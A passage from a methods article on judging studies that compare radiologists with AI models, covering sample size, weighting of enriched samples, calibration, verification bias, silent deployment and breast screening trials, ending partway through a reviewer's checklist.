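The first number is the variance in the radiologists' true AUCs (a standard deviation of 0.02). The second is the error specific to each reader, and the third is the error that all the differences share.

For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the standard error must be about the difference to be detected divided by 2.8, or about 0.018 for an AUC difference of 0.05. With 10 readers and 700 patients, the formula gives a variance of (0.000402 + 0.000136)/10 + 0.000264 = 0.000318, and so a standard error of 0.018. The table shows other combinations of readers and patients, after a correction for small numbers of readers.

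| Radiologists | Patients needed to detect 0.10 | Patients needed to detect 0.05 | Hours per reader to detect 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180 | 1,150 | 21 |
| 5 | 170 | 920 | 17 |
| 10 | 160 | 700 | 13 |
| 20 | 150 | 640 | 12 |

With two or three radiologists, no number of patients gives 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05. Hillis and Schartz similarly found in their MRI example that even 2,000 patients were not enough with three readers. Going from four readers to ten saves each reader eight hours but raises the total reading time from 84 hours to about 130. Going from ten to twenty saves each reader very little time.

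A set of 200 exams is therefore large enough to detect a difference of 0.10 but far too small for 0.05. A study of deterioration would probably need more patients than the table lists, because AUCs near 0.75 are less precise than the AUCs above 0.80 in these data. Finding enough patients who had the event may be harder than finding readers. A set of 700 patients with the same mix needs 280 who had the event, which requires a source cohort of 5,600 at a 5% event rate.

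## Weighting the results back to the clinic population

If investigators know how strongly they oversampled each group, they can correct the part of the distortion that comes from the sample's altered proportions. They give each sampled patient a sampling weight, which is the number of patients in the source cohort that the patient represents, and use these weights in every score. Pollsters do the same when they have interviewed too many people from one region.

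### Calculating the weights

1. List the strata from which the patients came. In each, count the patients in the source cohort (N) and in the sample (n).
2. Divide n by N to get the sampling fraction.
3. Invert the fraction. The weight is N/n.
4. Check that the weights of all sampled patients add up to the size of the source cohort.

For the NYU reader study, the published exam counts give these weights:

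| Stratum | Exams in the test set | Exams in the reader sample | Sampling fraction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event within 96 hours | 156 | 100 | 64% | 156/100 = 1.56 |
| No event within 96 hours | 614 | 100 | 16% | 614/100 = 6.14 |

The weights add up to 156 + 614 = 770, the number of exams in the test set.

The weights are only approximate because Shamout and colleagues took one exam per patient, but the 770 exams came from 718 patients. If all 52 repeat exams were followed by an event, the first stratum had only 104 patients and its weight should be 1.04. If none were, the second stratum had 562 patients and its weight should be 5.62. The team would also have to decide whether the results should describe patients or exams. A hospital that plans to run the model on every X-ray needs results per exam, so a patient with two eligible exams should count twice.

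Some designs select each patient independently with a planned probability, so the number drawn varies by chance. Huang found that weights based on the numbers actually drawn give more precise AUCs than weights based on the planned probabilities, even though the planned probabilities are correct. The gain in precision was large for a single AUC but small for the difference between two AUCs.

Nested case-control samples need a longer calculation, because patients who stay under observation longer have more chances of selection. If the investigators draw m comparison patients at each event, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the numbers of candidates at the events that happened while a patient was under observation, the chance of selecting that patient is:

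p = 1 − (1 − m/c₁) × (1 − m/c₂) × …

In the earlier example with three events, the patient observed throughout had a 4.2% chance of being selected, so gets a weight of 24. The patient who left at hour 20 had a 1% chance and gets a weight of 100. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues then rescale these weights to add up to the number of patients without an event in the cohort. They also estimated the selection probabilities with two kinds of regression model, and the results hardly changed.

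### Predictive values, net benefit and AUC

For any score based on a threshold, investigators add up weights instead of counting patients. Take a radiologist who flags 70 of the 100 event patients and 20 of the 100 non-event patients:

| Group | Patients in the sample | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, event (TP) | 70 | 1.56 | 109.2 |
| Flagged, no event (FP) | 20 | 6.14 | 122.8 |
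| Not flagged, event (FN) | 30 | 1.56 | 46.8 |
| Not flagged, no event (TN) | 80 | 6.14 | 491.2 |

The usual formulas then apply to the last column. Here t is the risk above which the hospital would act, and W is the sum of all the weights.

- PPV = TP / (TP + FP) = 109.2 / 232.0 = 47%. The raw counts give 78%.
- NPV = TN / (TN + FN) = 491.2 / 538.0 = 91%. The raw counts give 73%.
- Net benefit = [TP − FP × t/(1 − t)] / W. At t = 20% this is (109.2 − 122.8/4) / 770, or 10.2 per 100 patients.

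With only two strata, weighting is equivalent to recalculating each score for an event rate of 20.3%. Sensitivity and specificity stay at 70% and 80% because every patient in a stratum has the same weight. For the PR AUC, investigators recalculate the weighted PPV at every threshold and redraw the curve.

Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, a method called decision curve analysis. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) adapt the method to case-control samples. They also distinguish net benefit for treated patients, the usual measure, from net benefit for untreated patients, and define an overall net benefit.

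The weighted AUC gives each pair of one event patient (i) and one non-event patient (j) the product of their two weights:

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ Cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ

Cᵢⱼ is 1 if the event patient has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating discriminatory accuracy of models using partial risk-scores in two-phase studies* (2017) uses the same weighting for samples in which researchers measure some risk factors only in selected patients. For the 96-hour outcome at NYU, every pair has the same weight, 1.56 × 6.14 = 9.58, so the weights cancel out and the AUC doesn't change.

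Weighting does change the AUC for the shorter windows. At 24 hours, the non-event group in the reader sample should include about 53 patients who deteriorated later, each with a weight of 1.56, and 100 who had no event within 96 hours, each with a weight of 6.14. Weighting lowers the later deteriorators' share of this group from 34% to 12% (82 of 696), which matches the full test set. Shamout and colleagues could correct their radiologists' AUCs for 24, 48 and 72 hours using ratings they already have. This would show whether the radiologists and the model really tied at 24 hours.

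### Calibration and stated risks

The basic calibration measure is the ratio of observed to expected events. With weights it becomes:

O/E = Σ w y / Σ w p

Here y is 1 for patients who had the event and 0 for everyone else, and p is the stated risk. A calibration plot likewise shows weighted event frequencies against weighted average risks.

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 40 patients in the NYU reader sample a risk of about 10%. Because the sample is enriched with events, about 12 of them (30%) will have the event, and the model will appear to underestimate risk threefold. Weighting each patient who has the event by 1.56 and each patient who doesn't by 6.14 gives a frequency of (12 × 1.56) / (12 × 1.56 + 28 × 6.14) = 18.7 / 190.6, or 9.8%, which is close to the predicted 10%.

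Sometimes the stated risks themselves need correcting, for example when radiologists know that half the patients had the event, or when developers trained the model on an enriched dataset. If k is the sampling fraction for event patients divided by the fraction for non-event patients, the conversion is:

clinic risk = s / [s + k × (1 − s)]

Here, s is the risk stated for the sample. At NYU, k is 0.641/0.163, or about 3.9. A stated risk of 30% becomes 10%, and 60% becomes 28%. For a logistic regression trained on a sample like this, subtracting the natural logarithm of k (1.37) from the intercept makes the same correction.

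The conversion keeps patients in the same order, so it doesn't affect the AUC. Investigators should not use it on a model trained on ordinary patients, because that model's risks already fit the clinic. For radiologists, it assumes that they adjusted their estimates to the event rate they were told. After converting the risks, investigators still need weights for the observed frequencies, because the sample has too many events.

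### A validation study with and without weights

The breast cancer study by Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues, described earlier, also shows how far wrong calibration can go without weights.

| Measure | Full cohort | Samples without weights | Samples with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.69 | 18.4 | 1.68 |

The model did underestimate risk in this cohort, where there were 69% more cancers than it predicted. Without weights, there seemed to be 18 times as many as predicted, because half the women in each sample had cancer while the average predicted risk was still under 3%.

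A ratio of 18 is a fairly harmless mistake because nobody would believe it. The unweighted C-index of 0.61 is more dangerous because it looks like an ordinary result, and so does the unweighted calibration slope. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and one above 1 means they are too close together. The slope was 1.19 in the full cohort but below 1 in the unweighted samples, which would lead a developer to adjust the model in the wrong direction. On the unweighted decision curve, the model appeared no more useful than screening every woman, when it was better at risk thresholds between 3% and 7.5%.

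The unweighted samples also biased comparisons between two predictors, so they understated the gain from genetic information. Investigators can't assume that a bias cancels just because both predictors were tested on the same patients.

### Why the C-index changes when the AUC doesn't

For a fixed time window, the AUC compares pairs in which one patient had the event and the other did not. The C-index also includes pairs in which both patients had the event. Such a pair is ordered correctly if the patient who had the event first was given the higher risk. Enrichment makes these pairs much more common, and they are harder to order because both patients were at high risk.

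Simulations by Sanderson and colleagues, based on the Icelandic heart disease cohort, show the size of the effect in case-cohort samples. The C-index in the full cohort was 0.674. The second column below is approximate, calculated from the published event rate, and the other columns give the simulation results.

| Size of random subcohort | Pairs in which both men had an event | C-index without weights | C-index with weights | Standard error with weights |
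|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of the cohort | 86% | 0.552 | 0.675 | 0.018 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.591 | 0.675 | 0.011 |
| 30% | 39% | 0.637 | 0.674 | 0.008 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.655 | 0.674 | 0.007 |

In the full cohort, only about 16% of pairs consisted of two men with events. The unweighted results are close to what we would expect from a model that correctly orders 70% of the mixed pairs (one man with an event and one without) but only 53% of the pairs with two events. Such a model could help identify who would develop heart disease, but would be barely better than chance at predicting which of two men would develop it first. The correction weights each mixed pair by the inverse of the subcohort's sampling fraction, which is 33 for a 3% subcohort, and leaves the other pairs unchanged.

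In nested case-control samples, the uneven selection of comparison patients adds a second bias, which would affect an ordinary AUC too.

Papers that report a C-index should therefore state which pairs of patients it includes. Shamout and colleagues report a C-index of 0.713 for the version of their model that estimates risk over eight days, and say they computed it on test-set patients who had adverse events. If it includes only those patients, this version was fairly good at predicting who would deteriorate first. That would be evidence against the earlier rough estimate that the main image model could not do this at all, although the two versions differ and the C-index also covers events after 96 hours.

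### Comparing two scores on a matched sample

Huang's simulations are closer to a comparison of radiologists with a model, because they evaluate two scores on the same patients. Each simulated cohort had 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. Huang drew a random sample of the people with the disease and an equal number without it, matched on a third variable such as age group.

In simulations, a score with a true AUC of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.5 with the matching variable had an average unweighted AUC of about 0.71. With 400 people in each group, the unweighted 95% confidence interval included the true AUC in fewer than 20% of simulations. Weighting raised this to 95%.

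Huang then compared two scores that were equally good but had different correlations with the matching variable (0.5 and 0.1). The DeLong test, a standard test for comparing AUCs, should therefore find a significant difference only 5% of the time. It found one in 20% of studies with 100 people per group and 62% of those with 400. The larger studies did worse because they estimated the biased difference more precisely. The weighted test stayed at about 5%. When two scores had the same distribution and were equally related to the matching variable, their biases cancelled and the DeLong test worked.

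If a reader study matches patients on age or oxygen level, the radiologists could appear significantly better on an ordinary statistical test than an equally good model that relies more on the matching variable.

Matching can also hide a real difference. Huang compared two markers of cancer, PCA3 in urine and PSA in blood, in 570 men due for a prostate biopsy. In the full group, PCA3's AUC was higher by 0.117 (P = 0.0003). In a sample of 120 men with cancer and 120 without, matched on age, the unweighted difference was 0.092 and not significant (P = 0.061). Weighting raised it to 0.111 (P = 0.021). In another example, from an HIV vaccine trial, weighting hardly changed the AUCs because the weights didn't vary much.

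### Using the model's scores on the whole source cohort

Weights correct for strata that the investigators oversampled on purpose, but not for a random draw within a stratum that happened to produce patients whose outcomes were easy to predict. The model's scores can help detect such a draw, because the model can score the whole source cohort.

At 96 hours, the NYU image model had an AUC of 0.738 on the full test set and 0.808 on the reader sample, so the sample was easier for the model than the full set. The radiologists' averaged ratings had an AUC of 0.741 on the sample. It was probably somewhat easier for them too, but nobody knows by how much because they didn't read the rest of the test set.

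Researchers face the same problem whenever they have human judgements for a few items and automatic predictions for many. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, describe a general solution and apply it to the AUC. They take the estimate from the small sample and add a multiple of the difference between the automatic result on all the data and the one on the small sample.

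For a reader study, let R be the readers' AUC on the sample, and let M(sample) and M(all) be the model's AUCs on the sample and on the source cohort. The adjusted AUC for the readers is:

R(adjusted) = R − b × [M(sample) − M(all)]

If the sample is random within each outcome group, the part in square brackets is zero on average, so subtracting any fixed multiple of it leaves the readers' AUC correct on average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) makes the same point about a similar estimator and notes that a suitable coefficient reduces the variance.

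The adjusted AUC has the smallest variance when b is the covariance of the readers' and the model's sampling errors divided by the variance of the model's error. This equals r × SE(readers) / SE(model), where r is the correlation between the two errors. Zou and colleagues use a coefficient of this form and prove that, in large samples, the adjusted estimate is at least as precise as the original.

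The model's lead over the readers is then:

M(all) − R(adjusted) = [M(all) − R] + b × [M(sample) − M(all)]

With the NYU figures, this is (0.738 − 0.741) + b × (0.808 − 0.738), or −0.003 + 0.070b. The published confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 0.033 for the readers and 0.031 for the model, so b is about 1.09 times r. This calculation is not in the NYU paper, and it is only an illustration because r is unknown.

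| Correlation between the readers' and the model's errors (r) | Coefficient b | Readers' adjusted AUC | Model's lead | Approximate 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.741 | −0.003 | −0.08 to 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.722 | 0.016 | −0.06 to 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.703 | 0.035 | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.684 | 0.054 | 0.01 to 0.10 |

The two obvious ways to compare the radiologists with the model are extreme cases of this formula. Comparing the model's AUC on the full test set with the readers' AUC on the sample assumes that b is 0 and gives a tie. Comparing both on the same 200 exams assumes that b is 1 and gives the published lead of 0.067. At a correlation of 0.5, the adjusted lead is about half the published one and no longer statistically significant. The model's lead over a typical radiologist working alone would be about 0.014 larger in each case, because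 the readers' AUC of 0.741 comes from averaging two radiologists' ratings.

The team could estimate r from the raw ratings by leaving out one patient at a time and measuring how the two AUCs change together. The published figures give only a hint. The clinical-variables model was also scored on both sets, and its AUC was only 0.017 higher on the reader sample, compared with 0.070 for the image model. If the radiologists gained as little as the clinical-variables model did, the image model's lead over them would be about 0.014. But radiologists look at the same images as the image model, so they may have gained more.

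A more serious problem is that chance alone may not explain why the sample differs from the test set. A random draw would give a difference as large as 0.070 less than 1% of the time. If the rule of one exam per patient removed some difficult exams, the full test set and the reader sample represent slightly different populations, and M(all) is the wrong benchmark. The team could check this by applying the same rule to the full test set and recalculating the model's AUC.

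The adjustment is more useful when the source cohort is much larger than the sample, because the model's AUC in the cohort then has almost no sampling error. If the radiologists' and the model's AUCs in the sample each have a standard error of 0.034 and their correlation is 0.5, the adjustment would cut the standard error of the lead from 0.034 to 0.029. Radiologists would have to read about a third more exams to get the same reduction without the adjustment, which takes none of their time.

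### Adjusting the weights with known scores

Investigators can also use the model's scores to set the weights, so that the weighted sample matches the source cohort on those scores. Suppose 30% of the 614 non-event exams in the NYU test set have a high model score, but only 20 of the 100 in the reader sample do. Those 20 should represent 184 exams and the other 80 should represent 430, so each of the 20 gets a weight of 9.2 and each of the 80 gets 5.4, instead of 6.14 for all.

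If a radiologist wrongly flags half of the high-scoring exams and a tenth of the others, the original weights give a specificity of 82%. The adjusted weights give 78%, which is the radiologist's specificity for the mix of patients in the test set.

Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026) develop this method for AUC and PPV in *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment*. They also estimate each patient's risk before sampling, using information available for everyone, then split the cohort into three risk levels and sample patients with and without the event from each. The sample includes more high-risk patients without the event than a random draw would, but every patient still has a known chance of selection. At NYU, such a risk score could have come from vital signs and blood tests, which would be safer than using the scores of the image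 model under test.

### What weights cannot fix

Weighting changes how much each answer counts but not the answers themselves, so if seeing many event patients made the radiologists flag more exams, the weighted results still contain the extra false alarms. In the Swedish mammography study, for example, the study readers raised many more false alarms than the original screeners had on the same exams. Converted to a cancer rate of 1%, the study readers' results give a PPV of 2.5% and the original screeners' give about 12.5%. An investigator with only the enriched study would underestimate the PPV in the clinic by a factor of five, even after weighting correctly.

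Weighting can't account for patients who had no chance of selection. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can happen in matched studies, because non-event patients who resemble no event patient never enter the sample. If a study of lung nodules leaves out every benign nodule under 8 mm, researchers can't use it to estimate how often readers would raise false alarms about small ones. Likewise, the NYU weights adjust the results to match the 770 exams in the test set, but can't account for the exams that the team excluded because patients were still in hospital.

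If investigators did not record how they selected patients, the sampling fractions are unknown. They can still recalculate the PPV using an event rate from elsewhere, but this corrects only the proportion of event patients. It does not correct for event patients who are unusually sick. The same caution applies to a clinic outside the source cohort. The radiologist in the earlier table would have a PPV of 28% at the 10.1% event rate of the NYU team's later silent test, but the mix of events had also changed by then, so the 70% sensitivity might not hold.

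Very unequal weights also make the results less precise. A common approximation for the effective number of patients is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a study has 100 non-event patients, 90 difficult ones with a weight of 2 each and 10 easy ones with a weight of 80 each. The effective number is 980² / 64,360, or about 15, so the weighted specificity is about as precise as an unweighted one from 15 patients.

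Even with equal weights within each group, a weighted PPV can depend on a few answers. Suppose investigators take all 100 event patients and 100 of the 1,900 non-event patients from a cohort with a 5% event rate, so each non-event patient has a weight of 19. A radiologist who flags 70 event patients and 2 non-event patients has a weighted PPV of 70 / (70 + 38), or 65%. One fewer false alarm would raise it to 79%, and one more would lower it to 55%.

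## Confirming the result on unselected patients

Weighting the results of an enriched study restores the clinic's mix of patients but not its working conditions, so the results need to be confirmed on unselected patients. Four kinds of study can do this.

| Next step | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score the whole source cohort and compare the model with the original clinical reads | Ordinary event rate and working conditions | How many patients had disease that the original readers missed |
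| Run the model on new patients without showing anyone its output (silent deployment) | Current patients and live data | Whether clinicians would act on the output, and often how well they would have done themselves |
| Have clinicians record predictions before the outcome is known | A direct comparison on prognosis | Whether better predictions help patients |
| Randomise patients to care with or without the model | The effect on patients | Usually, whether the model alone is better than a clinician |

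Breast screening is the best field for checking enriched studies against practice, because researchers there have run large studies of most of these kinds.

### Comparing the model with the original reads

A screening archive contains a radiologist's decision on every mammogram, made in routine practice at the usual cancer rate. Investigators can run a model on the same mammograms and compare its results with those decisions without asking radiologists to read the images again. This also avoids the laboratory effect, in which radiologists read differently in a study than they do in practice.

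*Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies covering 131,822 women. Three compared AI with the original radiologist's decision, and 34 of the 36 AI systems in them were less accurate than that radiologist. In five small laboratory studies, with 1,086 women of whom 520 had cancer, all five AI systems were more accurate, either alone or as an aid to radiologists.

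These counts exaggerate the contrast. Of the 36 systems, 31 seem to be entries in one competition, all tested on the same 68,008 Swedish women. The other two studies that used radiologists' original reads were also enriched, with cancer rates of 8.4% and 22.2%, and each included one system that beat the radiologist. Only two of the five laboratory studies compared a model with radiologists. The other three compared radiologists with and without AI. The software also differed between the two groups of studies, so the review can't separate the effect of enrichment from the effect of weaker systems.

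The individual results are more informative. In the unenriched Swedish data, the original first readers had 77.1% sensitivity and 96.7% specificity. At the same sensitivity, the best competition entry had 88% specificity. AI had its largest lead in a laboratory study where 46% of the women had cancer. The five radiologists there averaged 82.0% sensitivity and 66.9% specificity, and at the same specificity the AI had 96.2% sensitivity. But specificity in ordinary US screening is about 89%, so these radiologists were either reading unusually difficult exams or raising far more false alarms than they would at work. The study readers in the Swedish rereading experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also raised far more false alarms than they would at work.

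Newer software has done better against original reads. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google model on mammograms from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first readers, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. The paper reports that the model's specificity was non-inferior, with a margin of five percentage points. That margin is generous, because the model could have raised false alarms for twice as many women without cancer as the first readers did (9.6% rather than 4.8%) and still been within it.

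When a model is compared with original reads, it and the radiologists also don't have the same information. The Google model used four images from one visit, whereas radiologists could often compare them with earlier mammograms. At women's first screening, when there were no earlier mammograms, the model flagged 7.1% of women and the first readers flagged 11.8%, and both found similar numbers of cancers. At later screenings, the model flagged more women than the readers did. The comparison therefore shows how the model performs against radiologists in their usual practice, but it doesn't show which would do better with the same images.

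### Disease that nobody looked for

The original radiologists also decided which women had further tests, and this causes *verification bias*. If a radiologist flagged a small cancer, a biopsy probably confirmed it. A cancer that only the model would have flagged was not investigated at the time, so it is in the records only if it was diagnosed later.

Suppose 80 women have a detectable cancer, and a radiologist and a model would each flag 56 of them, so both have a true sensitivity of 70%. Suppose also that follow-up reveals half the cancers the radiologist missed.

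| Who would flag the cancer | Cancers present | Cancers on record |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 44 | 44 |
| Radiologist only | 12 | 12 |
| Model only | 12 | 6 |
| Neither | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | 68 |

The radiologist's apparent sensitivity is 56/68, or 82%, and the model's is 50/68, or 74%. The radiologist seems clearly better, although the two are equally good. Six of the model's correct answers also count as false alarms. Freeman and colleagues also expect this bias to overstate an AI system's sensitivity and understate its specificity. In this example, it overstates the radiologist's sensitivity more than the model's.

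With no follow-up, the radiologist would have a sensitivity of 100% by definition and the model 79%. Longer follow-up reduces this bias, but it also changes which cancers count towards sensitivity. The Google model's sensitivity was 91.3% when Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers found at the original screening. It fell to 54.1% when they also counted cancers found over the next 39 months, including at the next routine screening. Some studies in the review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* counted only screen-detected cancers, while others added 12 or 24 months of follow-up, so their sensitivities are not comparable.

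Some cancers found three years later were probably not visible on the first mammogram, and a model can get credit for them by luck. The Google model flagged 25% of the women whose cancer was found at the next screening, but it marked the right place in only 53% of those it flagged. At the two services where staff had outlined the cancers, requiring a mark in the right place lowered the model's sensitivity from 61% to 55%. Kelly and colleagues couldn't apply the same requirement to the radiologists because they had not marked their findings digitally.

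The results of a meta-analysis in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) hint at how much verification bias matters. It covers 13 studies that compared screening with AI to conventional screening. Nine were retrospective simulations, and the cancer detection rate with AI was lower in six of these, the same in one and higher in two. In the other four studies, radiologists could act on what the AI flagged, and the detection rate was higher with AI in all four. Verification bias would produce this pattern, because a cancer that nobody looked for can't be counted as an AI detection in a simulation. But the studies also used AI in different ways, and several of the simulations tested uses meant mainly to save reading time.

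The remedy is to investigate at least some of the patients whom only the model flags. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which every exam above a set AI score went to a conference of radiologists, even if neither of the two original readers had flagged it. Those readers did not see the AI's results. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports a later trial, which invited women who had a negative mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9% and randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not.

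Verification bias is less of a problem in prognosis, because a hospital records a death no matter who read the X-ray. But original chest X-ray reports describe the lungs and rarely give the chance that the patient will deteriorate, so the NYU team couldn't look up radiologists' predictions for the other 570 exams in its test set.

### Silent deployment

In a silent deployment, the model scores new patients as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the scores. Once the outcomes are known, investigators compare them with the predictions. Because nobody acts on the scores, they can't affect the outcomes.

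The silent test by Shamout and colleagues ran from 22 May to 24 June 2020. It included 375 exams, 38 of which were followed by an event. The AUC was 0.717 (0.622–0.801), compared with 0.748 on an earlier test set. The two sets contain different exams, so a rough 95% interval for the change in AUC runs from −0.13 to 0.07. This range includes both a slight improvement on the new patients and a loss of half the model's advantage over chance. At the same pace and event rate, collecting 100 events would have taken about three months.

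The deployed model was a preliminary version of the one in the reader study. It averaged the predictions of 15 networks with a different design, trained on data from before the deployment. No radiologist rated the 375 exams. The deployment therefore showed that a similar model could run in the hospital and rank new patients reasonably well, but it did not test whether the model was better than radiologists.

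At 66 seconds per image, one radiologist could also have read all 375 exams in about seven hours, without enrichment distorting the answers. However, with only 38 events, the standard error of an AUC near 0.75 would have been about 0.047, compared with 0.034 for 200 exams split equally between patients with and without the event.

A silent deployment can also show that a model's threshold flags too many patients, which an AUC can't. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google model silently on 9,266 screening exams at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024. It separated breasts with and without cancer as well as before (AUC 0.98). But at the threshold the team had chosen from older data, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%.

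Newer mammography machines were probably part of the reason. In the retrospective data, the model had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer type of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older type from the same manufacturer. The team raised the threshold during the deployment, and the model then flagged 6.7% of women at one service and 10% at the other. A hospital that relied on the AUC alone would have learned about the extra false alarms only after it started using the model.

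Verification bias remains in a silent deployment, because a woman whom only the model flags still has no further tests.

### Predictions recorded before the outcome

The most direct test of the NYU claim would be to ask clinicians for predictions during ordinary work. When a patient has a chest X-ray, a radiologist or emergency doctor would record the probability of deterioration within 96 hours, without seeing the model's estimate. The event rate and the available information would then match clinical practice. Investigators could not select patients by outcome because nobody would know the outcomes yet.

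At a 10% event rate, such a study needs about 1,000 patients to include 100 events. If 20 clinicians took part, each would make only about 50 predictions. The main drawback is that each patient would probably get a prediction from only one clinician. The analysis has to allow for some clinicians seeing sicker patients than others.

Doctors may skip the prediction form when they are busy, perhaps especially when a patient is very ill. Investigators should compare the doctors and the model on the patients who have a doctor's prediction, then use the model's scores to check whether the skipped patients were different. Predictions can also affect outcomes, because a treating doctor who expects a patient to need intensive care may arrange the transfer. Asking a radiologist who isn't treating the patient reduces this problem, and so does scoring deaths separately.

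Few studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to have compared clinicians' predictions with a model's in this way. Developers of deterioration models usually compare them with simpler scores. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* tested its model at 21 hospitals, including on new patients in 2023 and 2024, but compared it with two standard early-warning scores and the model's predecessor. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* notes that machine-learning models often do better than such rule-based scores. That finding is useful to a hospital that already relies on one of these scores, but it doesn't show that a model predicts better than the doctor treating the patient.

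### What the breast screening trials tested

Randomised trials usually compare care with and without the model. The largest body of evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each exam and helped them detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

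The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one was due. This outcome avoids much of the verification problem because interval cancers are found in the same way in both groups. The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that also reports a 44% reduction in reading workload.

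| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval was just below the trial's non-inferiority limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior, but Gommers and colleagues did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

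The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers may therefore have been found at the next screening anyway, or never have caused harm. The AI group's higher sensitivity doesn't rule this out, because detecting either kind of cancer raises sensitivity.

The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where radiologists chose for each exam whether to use AI. After adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 37.4 per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 5.7 and 38.3 without AI.

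These results depend heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI software only for exams it had labelled normal and read the rest in their usual software, so the team had to change its analysis plan. Before adjustment, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it, and they recalled more women with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4). Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks that supported the adjusted detection result, but MASAI is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to reading with or without AI.

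### Which claims held

Enriched studies correctly showed that AI can help radiologists find more cancers. In the three laboratory studies of aided reading that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, AI raised sensitivity by 3 to 11 percentage points and hardly changed specificity. MASAI found a gain in sensitivity of about 7 points and no change in specificity. The gains are similar partly by luck, since the software was different and MASAI also used AI to decide how many radiologists read each exam.

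Whether AI could reduce interval cancers is still uncertain. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran AI on mammograms from 429 women who all later had an interval cancer. Because the sample included no healthy women, it can show how many of these cancers the AI would flag, but not how many false alarms it would raise. MASAI's result points towards fewer interval cancers but is also compatible with no reduction.

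Neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested whether a model alone is better than a radiologist. ScreenTrustCAD came closest. According to Sossavi and colleagues, AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists, finding 4.43 cancers per 1,000 women compared with their 4.50. It would have recalled 1.55% of women, and the two radiologists 2.93%. This is good evidence for the model because the study could investigate women whom only the AI had flagged. But a conference of radiologists discussed the flagged exams before recalling anyone, so the low recall rate presumably partly reflects their judgement.

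Trial results also apply to a particular version of the software, which the manufacturer may have replaced by the time the results are published. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* ran a newer version of the MASAI software on archived Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with an older version, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). Rescoring archived mammograms is an easy way to check that an update hasn't made the model worse, but it can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

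A trial of a COVID-19 deterioration model would compare patients whose doctors see its predictions with patients whose doctors don't. It would need about 3,200 patients in each group to detect a fall in the event rate from 10% to 8% with 80% power. The main outcome should be how patients fare, not the model's AUC, which may fall if early treatment prevents some of the events the model predicted.

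## Judging a published comparison

A reviewer usually has only the published paper, without the raw ratings or a later study on unselected patients. The ten checks below follow the order in which investigators make their decisions. The last column assumes the paper compares radiologists directly with a model, rather than comparing radiologists with and without the model's help.

### Ten checks

| Check | A bad answer | Side it tends to favour |
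|---|---|---|
| 1. Source cohort and event rate | The paper gives the event rate in the study but not in the clinic, or the event and non-event patients came from different places | The model, if it can recognise the hospital or scanner |
| 2. Sampling fractions | The paper doesn't say how many eligible patients each outcome group had | Neither, but nobody can weight the results |
| 3. Choice of exams | Someone picked exams by hand, or picked those that earlier readers got wrong | The model, if radiologists' errors guided the choice; the radiologists, if the model's errors did |
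| 4. Information for each side | One side had blood tests, earlier images or a clinical history that the other lacked | The better-informed side |
| 5. What readers heard | The paper doesn't say whether readers knew the event rate | Often the model on AUC and specificity, and the radiologists on sensitivity |
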